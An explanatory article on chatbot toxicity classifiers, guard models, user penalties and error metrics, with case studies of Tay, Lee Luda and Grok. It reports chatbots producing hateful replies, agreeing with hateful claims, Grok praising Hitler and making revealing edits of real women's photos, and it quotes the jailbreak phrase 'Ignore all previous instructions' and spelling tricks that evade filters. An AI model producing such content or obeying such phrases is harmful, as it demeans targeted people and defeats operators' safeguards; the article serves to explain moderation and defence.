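# Toxicity classifiers and user penalties in chatbots: how they work and how their results are measured

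## The parts of a chatbot's abuse controls

Some users insult chatbots, threaten them or press them for sexual talk, and chatbots sometimes produce insults and slurs of their own. Companies that run chatbots try to limit both problems with toxicity classifiers and user penalties. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores or labels a message, a reply or a whole conversation for toxicity, meaning language that insults, threatens, sexually harasses or demeans people. Each company defines toxicity more precisely in its own labelling guideline, so two companies can label the same sentence differently. A penalty is a measure against a user for abuse, ranging from a warning to a closed account. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda had both a classifier and penalties when it returned to the public in 2022.

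### What "abuse" covers

Directed abuse is hostile language that a user aims at the chatbot itself. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) gives a mild example: "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake". Solicitation is a user's request for toxic content, such as a racist story, and the request itself can be polite. Toxic output is toxic content that the chatbot produces. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) reprints a case in which a user told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo answered "Heck women :(".

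A detector for one kind of abuse can easily miss others. A search for second-person insults such as "you are stupid" finds an angry user but misses a polite request for a racist story, which insults nobody in the conversation. A classifier for toxic content is more likely to catch that request, but its flag does not show who the abuse is aimed at. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, defines harassment as harassing language "towards any target", which includes the chatbot, a neighbour and a character in a story.

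Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches by running a list of hostile phrases and OpenAI's content classifier over the same 1.5 million user messages from a public site where visitors try out and compare language models. Of the 31,755 messages the phrase list flagged, the classifier's harassment and hate categories also flagged 3,240, about one in ten. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.12. Some of the disagreement is error, since only about 40% of the phrase list's hits were genuine, but the two methods also catch different kinds of messages. Of 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged, 18 (8.1%) attacked the assistant, and most of the rest requested toxic content. The phrase list also caught jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to switch off a model's rules, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", which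 may prepare the way for solicitation but contains no toxic word.

Word lists have trouble even when they only have to detect directed abuse. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had gender studies students label messages to three chatbots, and 92% of the abuse the students found was aimed at the chatbot. "I wanna see you naked" counted as sexual harassment although it contains no explicit term. "Wtf" is explicit, but people also type it out of surprise or frustration, and the annotators disagreed over whether it was abuse.

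An operator cannot infer toxic output from what users write. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 hand-written prompts on GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. People labeled the prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which covers more than toxicity. They judged 618 prompts harmful, and 581 of those received harmless replies. Of the 46 harmful replies, 9 followed harmless prompts. One of those 9 prompts was a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, a historical torture instrument, and the model replied by describing how it crushes fingers.

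A classifier that reads only the chatbot's reply can also miss harmful replies, because "Yes, exactly" looks harmless without the hateful claim it answers. Dinan and colleagues call a chatbot's agreement with such claims the yea-sayer effect. To detect it, a classifier needs the user's message as well as the reply.

### One message through the system

In a system with every part in place, a message such as "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake" first goes through an input check. The operator can send the text to an outside service such as the one in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a yes-or-no flag. Or it can run a guard model, a language model trained or prompted to judge text against a written policy. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as monitors outside the chatbot, so the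 operator doesn't need to alter the chatbot's own model. If the input check flags the message, the operator can stop there and show a stock answer, or let the message through and record the flag.

The chatbot's model then writes a reply, and an output check examines the draft. Chatbots usually display their answers word by word, but OpenAI's service returns its scores only once the whole reply is written, so the operator must either delay showing the text or risk having to retract it. OpenAI also warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses.

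The operator can then send the reply, replace it or refuse to answer. Hu and colleagues tested a form of replacement in which a second model rewrites a flagged reply and the same filter checks the rewrite once. If the rewrite fails, the system blocks the turn. Of the 1,250 turns, 85.68% ended in a safe and relevant reply when the system blocked flagged replies, and 95.04% did when it tried rewriting them first. Both versions sent the same 30 harmful replies, because the filter never flagged them.

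An operator can run either check alone. In the same test, an input check alone left only 47.84% of turns with a safe and relevant reply because it blocked many prompts that the model would have handled well. Harmful replies reached the user in 1.28% of turns with the input check alone, 2.40% with the output check alone, and 0.96% with both. These gaps are large because the test was designed so that about half the prompts were harmful. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of traffic, removing the input check and keeping the output check lowered the share of turns in which a harmless prompt led to a block from 0.118% to 0.093%. The harmful share of displayed replies rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%. Software labeled the prompts and replies in this traffic because privacy rules kept people from reading it.

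After the reply, the system may make an entry in the user's record. An operator that records flags on messages and replies in the same way will blame some users for the chatbot's mistakes, because a flag on a reply, unlike one on a user's message, may be evidence only about the chatbot, as in the thumbscrew case. The record must also be linked to an identity. Microsoft offers companies that use its hosted models a list of potentially abusive users, compiled from the content of requests and the user information those companies send.

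The last part is the penalty, which applies if the user's record passes a limit. Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring* page for its healthcare chatbot service describes a simple version. The service blocks and logs each problematic prompt, and it blocks users who send several in a short period. If the user has not signed in, the service can block only the conversation. The organisation that runs the chatbot can review the logged prompts and lift the block. Such a system has two separate settings, one for how bad a message must be to count and one for how many counted messages bring a penalty. Companies differ a good deal in how they set the second, through strikes, suspensions and bans.

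### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The first setting is the threshold, the score above which the system acts on a message. A flag is the classifier's decision that a message or reply is over the threshold. Dinan and colleagues, for example, counted a text as toxic when the Perspective API, an online toxicity scorer, gave it 0.5 or more, but they could have chosen another cutoff. A threshold's meaning can also change when the classifier is updated. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its scores and tells developers that rules based on them may need recalibration.

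Four quantities describe how well the flags match the truth:

- Recall is the share of truly toxic items that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly toxic.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are truly toxic before any filtering.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged items that are toxic, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.

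Hu and colleagues report counts from a real case, though for "harmful" replies instead of "toxic" ones. Of 1,250 replies, 46 were harmful, a base rate of 3.7%. Their output filter flagged 120 replies, including 16 of the harmful ones, so its recall was 35% (16 out of 46) and its precision was 13% (16 out of 120). The other 104 flags fell on the 1,204 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 8.6%.

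Lowering the threshold makes the system flag more, so recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same. The number of blocked turns can rise sharply. The filter in that study grades severity, and the researchers blocked 1.8% of turns when they blocked only replies graded "high", 9.6% when they blocked "medium" and above, and 41.0% when they blocked "low" and above. Precision usually falls as the threshold is lowered. According to Google's machine-learning course, a higher threshold typically raises precision but does not guarantee it, because the items no longer flagged may include true cases as well as false alarms.

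Google advises developers to favour recall when a miss is the worse mistake, and to watch the false positive rate when a false alarm is worse. A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss much of the harmful content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose language models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. An operator may want a low threshold for replacing a reply, since replacing a harmless one is only a small nuisance, and a higher threshold for adding an entry to a user's record.

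### An example with 100,000 messages

Suppose users send a chatbot 100,000 messages and 0.9% of them are abusive. Zeng and colleagues reported a similar rate, estimating that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant, including through jailbreaks and sexual pressure. They add that their data comes from a site people use to probe models, so the figure should not be applied to chatbots in general.

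If 900 of 100,000 messages are abusive, a classifier with 90% recall catches 810 of them and misses 90. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 991 of the 99,100 harmless messages. Only 810 of the 1,801 flagged messages are abusive, so the precision is 45%. The precision is low because harmless messages far outnumber abusive ones, so even a 1% false positive rate produces many false flags.

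The middle row of the table shows this case. The other two rows use invented but plausible error rates to show what a lower and a higher threshold might do.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Abusive messages caught | Abusive messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 3% | 855 | 45 | 2,973 | 22% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 810 | 90 | 991 | 45% |
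| Higher | 70% | 0.2% | 630 | 270 | 198 | 76% |

The general rule is short. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same classifier's precision therefore changes when the traffic changes. One of the three systems that Cercas Curry and colleagues studied was CarbonBot, a chatbot that tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers, and 6.7% of the labels on its messages were abusive. At that base rate the middle classifier would reach a precision of 87%. On a test set that is half abusive it would reach 99%, so precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to precision on a live service. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a classifier that never flags anything would judge 99.1% of the 100,000 messages correctly, while the middle classifier judges 98.9% correctly.

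A false positive rate of 1% is also rather optimistic. The variants of *PGuard* (2026), a guard model, block an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries. With 90% recall and the traffic in the example, rates like these would lower precision to about 14% to 18%.

Penalties depend on how false flags accumulate for each user. If each harmless message has a 1% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, someone who sends a hundred harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag and about an 8% chance of three or more. Real errors are probably not independent. A user whose ordinary slang triggers the classifier once will trigger it again, so a rule that requires several flags before a penalty protects that user less than it would if errors were independent.

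### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about these controls comes from several kinds of sources. Case reports describe what went wrong with one chatbot, but seldom how often. Benchmark tests measure recall and false alarms on texts with known labels, but the tester chooses the mix of texts. Studies of chatbot logs cover real users, though researchers have to guess their intentions from what they wrote. Company rules list the penalties an operator may impose, not how often it imposes them. The best evidence on whether a penalty changes behaviour is a field experiment, in which an operator treats comparable users differently and counts what they do next, though the result applies first to that service and those users. Statistical theory shows how much a sample of a given size can support, provided the sample was drawn fairly and labelled well. Developers' own figures can draw on traffic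 that outsiders cannot examine, but they depend on which replies the developer sampled and who judged them.

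## Case reports: Tay, Lee Luda and Grok

A chatbot may insult people because of its training data, its users' actions, a filter that missed the reply, or the instructions its maker gave it. More than one of these contributed in the cases of Tay, Lee Luda and Grok.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot had the persona of a young woman and was designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Users of an anonymous message board set out to teach it racist statements, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* quotes the apology by Peter Lee, Microsoft's vice president for research, who took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

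The users acted in bad faith, but they could do this damage only because Microsoft let Tay learn from strangers while it was posting in public. Tay is therefore a poor guide to chatbots that don't learn from their users after release. Luda was one of these, according to its maker.

### Luda's first three weeks

Scatter Lab, the South Korean start-up that later made the character-chat app zeta, released Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Luda wrote like a 20-year-old female university student, in the casual style of a messaging app, and Scatter Lab wanted it to become everyone's first AI friend. About 820,000 people talked to it before the company took it offline less than three weeks after launch.

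Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on some 9.4 billion messages that it had collected through two of its other apps from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app. Luda replied to each user with a message selected from a database of 100 million written by women in their twenties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, which describes the privacy regulator's investigation.

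Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, described Luda's original safeguards in an interview for *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021). He said the company ran a pilot with roughly 2,000 people for about six months before the launch, picked biased and violent keywords out of their conversations, and banned Luda from using them. The Korea Herald describes Luda as set "not to accept" certain keywords, so the company may also have checked users' messages against the list.

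The trouble began on 30 December, when a post about sexualising Luda appeared on Arca.live, a forum that Oh describes as male-dominated. Users wrote guides with titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave" and attached screenshots of sexual conversations as proof. Screenshots of hateful replies followed. When a user asked about lesbians, Luda answered with words such as "disgusting" and "creepy". It also wrote that Black people looked creepy and, when asked about being disabled, that disabled people had no choice but to die, as Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* (Iruda is another spelling of Luda).

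Kim responded on the company's blog on 8 January 2021, writing that he had expected users to behave this way and that no keyword filter could stop every inappropriate conversation. The company planned to use the hostile messages as training material and to have first results by the end of March. It kept Luda running at first, but on 11 January it apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks and announced a suspension, as Bu reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Oh criticises the delay and points out that Scatter Lab suspended Luda only after users had also accused the company of leaking personal data.

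In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, including using customers' private messages without their explicit consent. Oh gives the fine as 133 million won, but Chea lists a penalty of 55.5 million and an administrative fine of 47.8 million, which add up to the regulator's figure of 103.3 million.

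### Why the safeguards failed

A list of banned words drawn from 2,000 people was bound to have gaps. If one user in 5,000 would think of a particular way to draw out a hateful reply, there would be a 67% chance that nobody in a 2,000-person pilot would try it, but about 164 of 820,000 users would. Kim conceded this point to Chea and called the keyword bans insufficient for that reason. Jeon Chang-bae, chairman of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, had told The Korea Times (2021) that the company should have done enough simulations and beta tests before opening Luda to the public. Scatter Lab had tested Luda for half a year, but with a group about 1/400 the size of its eventual audience.

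A bigger pilot would have produced a longer list, but many of Luda's worst replies contained no word that belongs on one. "Disgusting", for example, can describe spoiled food. Luda reused messages from other conversations, so a reply it gave to a question about lesbians may have been harmless where it was first written. Nobody outside the company knows where those sentences came from, but a filter that checks only the reply would let them through either way. Kim later gave Chea the similar example of "I don't like that person", which is not discriminatory in itself but can be in some contexts.

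The Korea Herald's subheading described Luda as "taught hate speech", which suggests that users had corrupted it as they did Tay. Kim rejected the comparison with Tay because Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. Oh agrees that Luda was limited to a database that predated its release, and adds that the hateful replies appeared within days, too soon for users to have taught them. The speed of the failure is weak evidence, since Tay learned from users and went wrong within hours. Luda's design is a better argument, because if it could only choose among stored messages, users could steer it towards a hateful one but could not add one.

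That puts more of the blame on the data. Oh doubts that romantic chats between men and women were filled with hatred of gay people, and notes that Scatter Lab never disclosed what the messages contained. But a small share of hateful messages would have been enough. If one in 10,000 of the 100 million stored messages was hateful, the program had 10,000 hateful replies to choose from, and a question about lesbians would tend to bring up the ones about lesbians. Messages that rare are also hard to remove, because a reviewer would have to read thousands of harmless messages to find each hateful one.

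### Screenshots as evidence

Almost everything the public knows about Luda's replies comes from screenshots that users chose to post. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, also relies on screenshots in its entry for Luda, *Incident 106*. The entry lists 13 press reports, compared with 28 for Tay, but these counts measure press attention. Several of the articles about Luda repeat the same reply about lesbians, so a dozen reports may be based on a handful of conversations.

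In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined a larger set. They collected posts from the first eight days of January 2021 on a Luda board at DC Inside, a Korean forum similar to Reddit, and kept 639 conversations. Three researchers labelled each conversation by type, then used the post's title to help judge whether the user was testing Luda. They classed 41.79% as friendly or romantic and 23.48% as hostile. The hostile group consisted of 89 conversations with sexual perversion or harassment and 61 with hate speech or contentious social issues, so it includes some political arguments that were not abuse. The researchers agreed less on those 61 than on most other types. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two annotators, was 0.56 for that group and 0.81 for the sexual one.

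The study's individual examples are at least as useful as its percentages. In some conversations, Luda was the first to raise controversial content, with users who weren't testing it, and they told the forum they were astonished. This is good evidence that malicious users weren't the only ones who got hateful replies. In another conversation, a user got Luda to give a sexual reply without using any explicitly harassing words, and the filter missed it.

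The 23.48% is a share of posted screenshots, and users don't post at random. Let *p* be the hostile share of the posted conversations and *h* the hostile share of all conversations. If users post a hostile conversation *k* times as often as any other, then

*h* / (1 − *h*) = (1/*k*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 23.48%, the true share would be 3.0% if users were ten times as likely to post a hostile conversation as any other, and 0.3% if they were a hundred times as likely. If embarrassment made them half as likely, it would be 38%. Nobody has measured *k*, so the screenshots are compatible with all three shares. Cho and colleagues warn that one forum may not represent users as a whole.

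Screenshots can also be faked. Kim told Chea that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were "either manipulated or mosaics", but he offered no evidence and did not explain what he meant by mosaics. He said this in an answer about personal data, so he probably meant screenshots that seemed to reveal names or addresses. His claim does not disprove the hateful replies. The company had apologised for them, and that apology is better evidence that Luda produced them than the screenshots are. Only Scatter Lab could have counted how often Luda produced hateful replies. By August 2021 the company said it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected in developing Luda. If those included users' chats with the chatbot, nobody can count the replies now.

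### The repair

Scatter Lab first labelled its data. It wrote a guideline based on government guidance, research on AI ethics and common social norms, and had three people check each item for discrimination. Having three people check each item can reduce careless mistakes. If each person gets 10% of items wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote gets only 2.8% wrong. But a vote does not correct mistakes caused by a prejudice they share. Kim did not tell Chea how the company settled disagreements between the three.

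The company also changed how Luda produced its replies. Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the new version ran on Luda Gen1, a generative model that composed each sentence during the conversation. Kim had given the reason a year earlier, saying that people would not accept a chatbot that repeated their private messages, however carefully the company removed names and numbers. The effect on toxicity is less clear. A company can in principle screen a fixed list of 100 million replies before launch, but it cannot list every sentence a generative model might write, so it depends more on the model's training and on checks during the conversation.

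Scatter Lab published its own ethical guidelines in early 2022 and replaced them that August with an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist". According to Oh, the company wrote the checklist with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state-funded policy institute, and with academics, lawyers and civic groups. Oh also writes that it followed the ten requirements of the national AI ethics guidelines, which include respect for diversity, accountability and safety. Scatter Lab discussed a draft at a Ministry of Science and ICT forum in June, as Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. Kim presented the final draft at the next forum on 26 August, when Luda 2.0 was already in an open beta test, according to Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. The checklist was voluntary, and the ministry planned to base model checklists that any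 company could adopt on it and similar ones.

In the same month, Scatter Lab introduced an abuse detection model and a penalty system, both based on the checklist. These were the only parts of the repair that dealt with users' conduct. Lee does not report how the model graded abuse, or whether offenders received a warning, a timeout or a ban. Oh, who analysed the checklist line by line, does not describe grades or penalties either, so it is unclear whether the model caught only crude messages or also the indirect approaches that had got past the first filter. Scatter Lab said in October that it would strengthen the penalties after the launch and keep monitoring problem keywords.

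### The dispute over the persona

Oh argues that Scatter Lab fixed everything except its most important decision, to make Luda a young woman. The company had also chosen data to fit that persona. The messages came mostly from Science of Love, an app that analyses people's chats to estimate how much a partner likes them, and Scatter Lab filtered out subjects that did not suit a female student, such as military service and professional work. Oh suggests that Luda therefore learned the role young women play when they write to men they are attracted to, which would help explain its answers to sexual demands. On this view, the harassment followed from the design, but Scatter Lab treated it as an engineering problem that better data and training would solve. Oh found only one sentence about sexual harassment in the checklist, a statement that the company had seriously considered the issue, and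 calls it vague and perfunctory.

Scatter Lab has defended the persona. In January 2021 Kim wrote that the company was considering both male and female chatbots and the female one was ready first. Its product chief, Choi Ye-ji, said in a broadcast interview that most of the development team were women, who expected to do better with a female character, and that the main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Kim told Chea that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda and that he could not accept the claim that the company had made it for sexual harassment. Oh responds that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers are men.

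Whether Luda's persona attracted abuse is a separate question from who designed it and why. Kim wrote in his blog post that whether the company presented a chatbot as male or female made no big difference to swearing and harassment. If he is right, a male Luda would have received much the same treatment. A test would give comparable users a male and a female version of the same chatbot and count the abusive messages. Neither Kim nor Oh reports such a test.

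Part of Oh's objection would still hold even if the test showed no difference. Oh recalls that Apple's assistant Siri used to answer a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could". That reply contains nothing a toxicity filter would flag, yet it presents a female character who puts up with abuse. A character's designers must decide how it should reply to harassment, since a classifier cannot make that decision. However, Oh goes too far in writing that the company's solution did not address how users behaved towards Luda. The penalty system was meant to address that behaviour, although how it works remains unclear.

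### Where the 99.56% comes from

From 4 to 23 October 2022, Scatter Lab ran a split test, giving some users a new version of Luda and others the old one. The old version was presumably an earlier model from the beta test, since the original Luda had been offline for 21 months. Lee reports that the weekly volume of conversation per user rose by about 40% with the new model. In the same announcement, Scatter Lab said it had randomly sampled responses and found 99.56% of them safe, above its target of 99%. It opened Luda 2.0 to the public on 27 October.

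A random sample is much better evidence about frequency than a collection of screenshots, because nobody has picked the replies for being shocking or funny. But Lee's report does not give the sample size, define "safe" or identify the judges, so its figure, about one unsafe reply in 227, is hard to assess. It is also unclear whether the judges saw the model's drafts or only the replies that had passed the filters.

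Lee gives a safe response rate only for the new model, so it cannot show that Luda 2.0 was safer than the beta version, let alone the Luda of 2020. Scatter Lab had by then changed the labels, the model and the treatment of abusive users, so even if safety had clearly improved, readers could not tell which change was responsible.

The 99% target deserves the same caution, because Scatter Lab both set it and judged whether it was met. In January 2021 Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the internet company Daum, had called for a similar test. He wanted Scatter Lab to suspend Luda and bring it back only after it met a minimum standard on discrimination and hate, in line with social norms.

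In the split test, users of the new model also took about 85% more screenshots per person. If they posted the same fraction of their screenshots as before, and the same fraction of the posted ones showed an unsafe reply, the number of embarrassing screenshots online would have risen by about 85% even though Luda was no less safe.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users' posts on the social network X. Outsiders can therefore read its replies until someone deletes them, whereas Luda's conversations were private unless a user shared them.

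On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI began deleting the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X, which implies that any earlier check at that stage was missing or too weak. On 12 July xAI apologised and attributed the posts to an update to the software around the Grok account, not to the underlying language model. The update had been active for 16 hours.

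xAI had run experiments on Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. With these lines in place, according to xAI, Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

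xAI's diagnosis is more precise than the one Scatter Lab gave for Luda, because xAI identified particular sentences and tested their effect. But it is still the company's own account, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without the same software. Musk instead wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both descriptions can be true, since users supplied the extremist posts, as they had with Tay, and xAI had instructed Grok to match their tone.

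The question of blame came up again around the start of 2026, when users asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases minors, to show them in bikinis or other scanty clothing, and Grok posted the results. On 2 January, Reuters and other outlets quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" from the Grok account. A language model writes that account's replies, so the admission is weak evidence of what xAI had found.

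The companies first responded by warning users. In the first days of January, Musk and X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X listed permanent suspension among its measures against illegal content. The warning treated the user as the author of the image and Grok as a tool. It covered only illegal content, although an edited picture of an adult in a bikini can humiliate the person in it even where it is not clearly illegal.

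Within two weeks X had restricted the tool as well. On 9 January it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop all users, including paying subscribers, from using the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk continued to stress, correctly, that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, but X could have refused those requests from the start.

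## How toxicity classifiers are designed and trained

Scatter Lab first protected Luda with a list of banned words and later added a trained model. Operators can now choose from several other designs. Each uses information that simpler designs don't use, and often costs more.

### Keyword lists

A keyword filter compares each message with a list of banned words and flags any match. It needs no training data and very little computing power, and an operator can add a new slur within minutes. The matched word also clearly explains each flag, which helps when a user complains.

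Luda's list missed replies that were hateful only in context. Shin, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Detection in Chatbot Data Using KoELECTRA*, point out that word lists also fail when writers change the spelling. One message in their data reads "ssss eeeeee xxxx". There are too many variants for an operator to list them all. If each letter of a five-letter word can be kept or replaced with one of three lookalikes, the word has 1,024 spellings, and adding spaces or repeating letters creates more.

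### Training a classifier on labelled text

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so nobody has to list toxic words. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier infers the labelling guideline from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. It never receives the guideline itself. If the labels are wrong, it learns those mistakes too.

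Two Korean projects from 2021, the year Luda went offline, show this in practice. Shin and colleagues, who included staff of the chatbot company SimSimi, trained a classifier on replies from its chatbot, which has been running since 2002 and learns its answers from users. *A New Dataset for Korean Toxic Comment Detection* (Park, Na and Park, 2021), from Seoul National University and the AI company TUNiB, presents 100,000 labelled online comments and cites the Luda affair as a reason for the work.

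Designing a toxicity classifier starts with a guideline that defines what to label. Park and colleagues defined 13 attributes: swearing, insults, threats, obscenity, encouragement of crime, and eight kinds of hate speech, such as hatred based on sex, age or disability. Each comment received a score from 0 to 4 for each attribute. Indirect or merely negative remarks scored 1 or 2, and direct attacks scored 3 or 4. SimSimi's guideline for "bad words" is broader than toxicity, since it also covers gambling, fraud, drug sales and tragic events.

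The next step is to choose the texts. A random sample would contain few examples of the rarer kinds of abuse. Park and colleagues took most of their comments from entertainment news, then added comments from religious news, news about sexual minorities and two online forums to get at least 600 examples of each attribute. The resulting dataset still had 57,806 labels for insults and only 637 for religious hatred, so a classifier trained on it has far fewer examples of religious hatred to learn from.

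Several people then label each text. SimSimi had at least ten raters judge each reply, and the share who objected became its score. Shin and colleagues sorted the scores into low, medium and high classes, with boundaries at one third and two thirds. Ten raters are more than most projects can afford, but chance still has a large effect on the labels. If 40% of all possible raters would object to a reply, it belongs in the medium class, but a panel of ten would put it in the low class 38% of the time.

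Park and colleagues hired two workers to score comments and had them practise on about 7,000 first. For the 20,000 comments meant for validation and testing, the researchers compared the two workers' scores. They used the higher score if the two differed by one point, used the average if they differed by two, and discarded the comment if they differed by three or more. This rule favours higher toxicity scores, because a comment that one worker scored 0 and the other scored 1 counts as a 1. Discarding comments also makes the test easier, since the comments that people disagree about most are probably hard for a classifier too. This is one reason to be cautious about the F1 of 0.963 that their best model reached. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

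Now the training can begin. Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. Shin and colleagues used KoELECTRA, which had learned Korean by detecting words that another model had swapped into sentences. For each message the classifier computes a number *z*, which can be positive or negative, and turns it into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

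*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Let *y* be 1 if the label is toxic and 0 if it is harmless. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine *z*, to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible on average:

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Suppose people have labelled the message "you're useless" as toxic, and the untrained classifier gives it a *z* of −1.386, which is a score of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*, here −0.8, so a higher *z* would lower the loss. If a small change in the weights raises *z* by 0.8, the score rises to 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.03. The training program repeats this adjustment many times over thousands of messages. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A score of 0.01 for the same message would give a loss of 4.61, compared with 0.01 for a score of 0.99. With three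 classes, as in the SimSimi project, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct class.

Shin and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.1% and an F1 of 0.661 on the tenth of the data they held back, about 35,000 replies. They call the F1 a weighted average over the three classes, but an average weighted by class size cannot fall below about 0.79 when accuracy is 86.1%, so the figure is probably a plain average. If so, the classifier did much worse on the smaller classes than the accuracy suggests. The classifier also rated low replies as high more often than it rated high replies as low.

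Misspelling was one cause of error. The replies that the classifier got wrong had 1.33 spelling mistakes on average, compared with 1.17 for the ones it got right. That difference is small, but the model also replaced more of the text in the misjudged replies with a placeholder for unknown words (2.7%, compared with 1.5%). Developers can make a classifier more robust through random masking, where they hide random characters or words in the training sentences but keep the labels, so that the classifier cannot depend on one exact spelling.

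Masking does not correct wrong labels. Shin and colleagues found that slang and new words often scored too low, perhaps because many raters did not recognise them. One reply, an abbreviated slogan that wishes Chinese people dead, had a score of only 0.1. The classifier put it in the medium class, which was closer to the truth than its label, but this counted as a mistake in the test.

After training, the scores may still be too confident. If 100 messages score about 0.9 and only 70 of them are toxic, the classifier is off by 20 percentage points in that range. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all score ranges, giving more weight to ranges with more messages. A common fix is to divide *z* by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) used a single temperature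 to reduce the calibration error of a classifier called ResponseGuard from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Like precision, calibration depends on the mix of messages. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on data that is half toxic, and an operator uses it on a service where 0.9% of messages are toxic. If the toxic and harmless messages are otherwise similar in both places, a message that scores 0.9 on the service has a 7.6% chance of being toxic. An operator who wants to penalise users only when a message is more than 90% likely to be toxic has to recalibrate the classifier on its own traffic.

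The last step is to choose the threshold on data that played no part in the training. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give an unusually explicit rule from Google DeepMind. Their classifier detects requests for help with cyberattacks, not toxicity, but the method is the same. They chose the threshold with the smallest weighted error, giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and ordinary prompts are not. With a false positive rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, the weighted error on their validation data is

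(50*f* + 5*m*) / 55.

A threshold with 1% false alarms and 5% misses has a weighted error of 1.36%. A stricter threshold with 0.2% false alarms and 10% misses has a weighted error of 1.09%, so the rule selects it even though it misses twice as many attacks. The researchers then measured the final error on separate test data, because a threshold tends to perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

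### Where the training data comes from

Park and colleagues used social media comments because they are public and plentiful. But commenters mostly write about celebrities, politicians and each other. They rarely try to get a chatbot to write a racist story, so such data probably contains few examples of solicitation. Shin and colleagues report that conversations with a chatbot also contain more irregular spelling than comments.

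Real chatbot logs are closer to the traffic that a classifier will face. Choi and colleagues drew training prompts for their guard model from two public collections of conversations and used labels from OpenAI's moderation service to balance harmful and harmless prompts. This means people have far less to read, but abuse that OpenAI's service misses is less likely to end up among the harmful examples. Logs also carry the privacy risk that led to Scatter Lab's fine.

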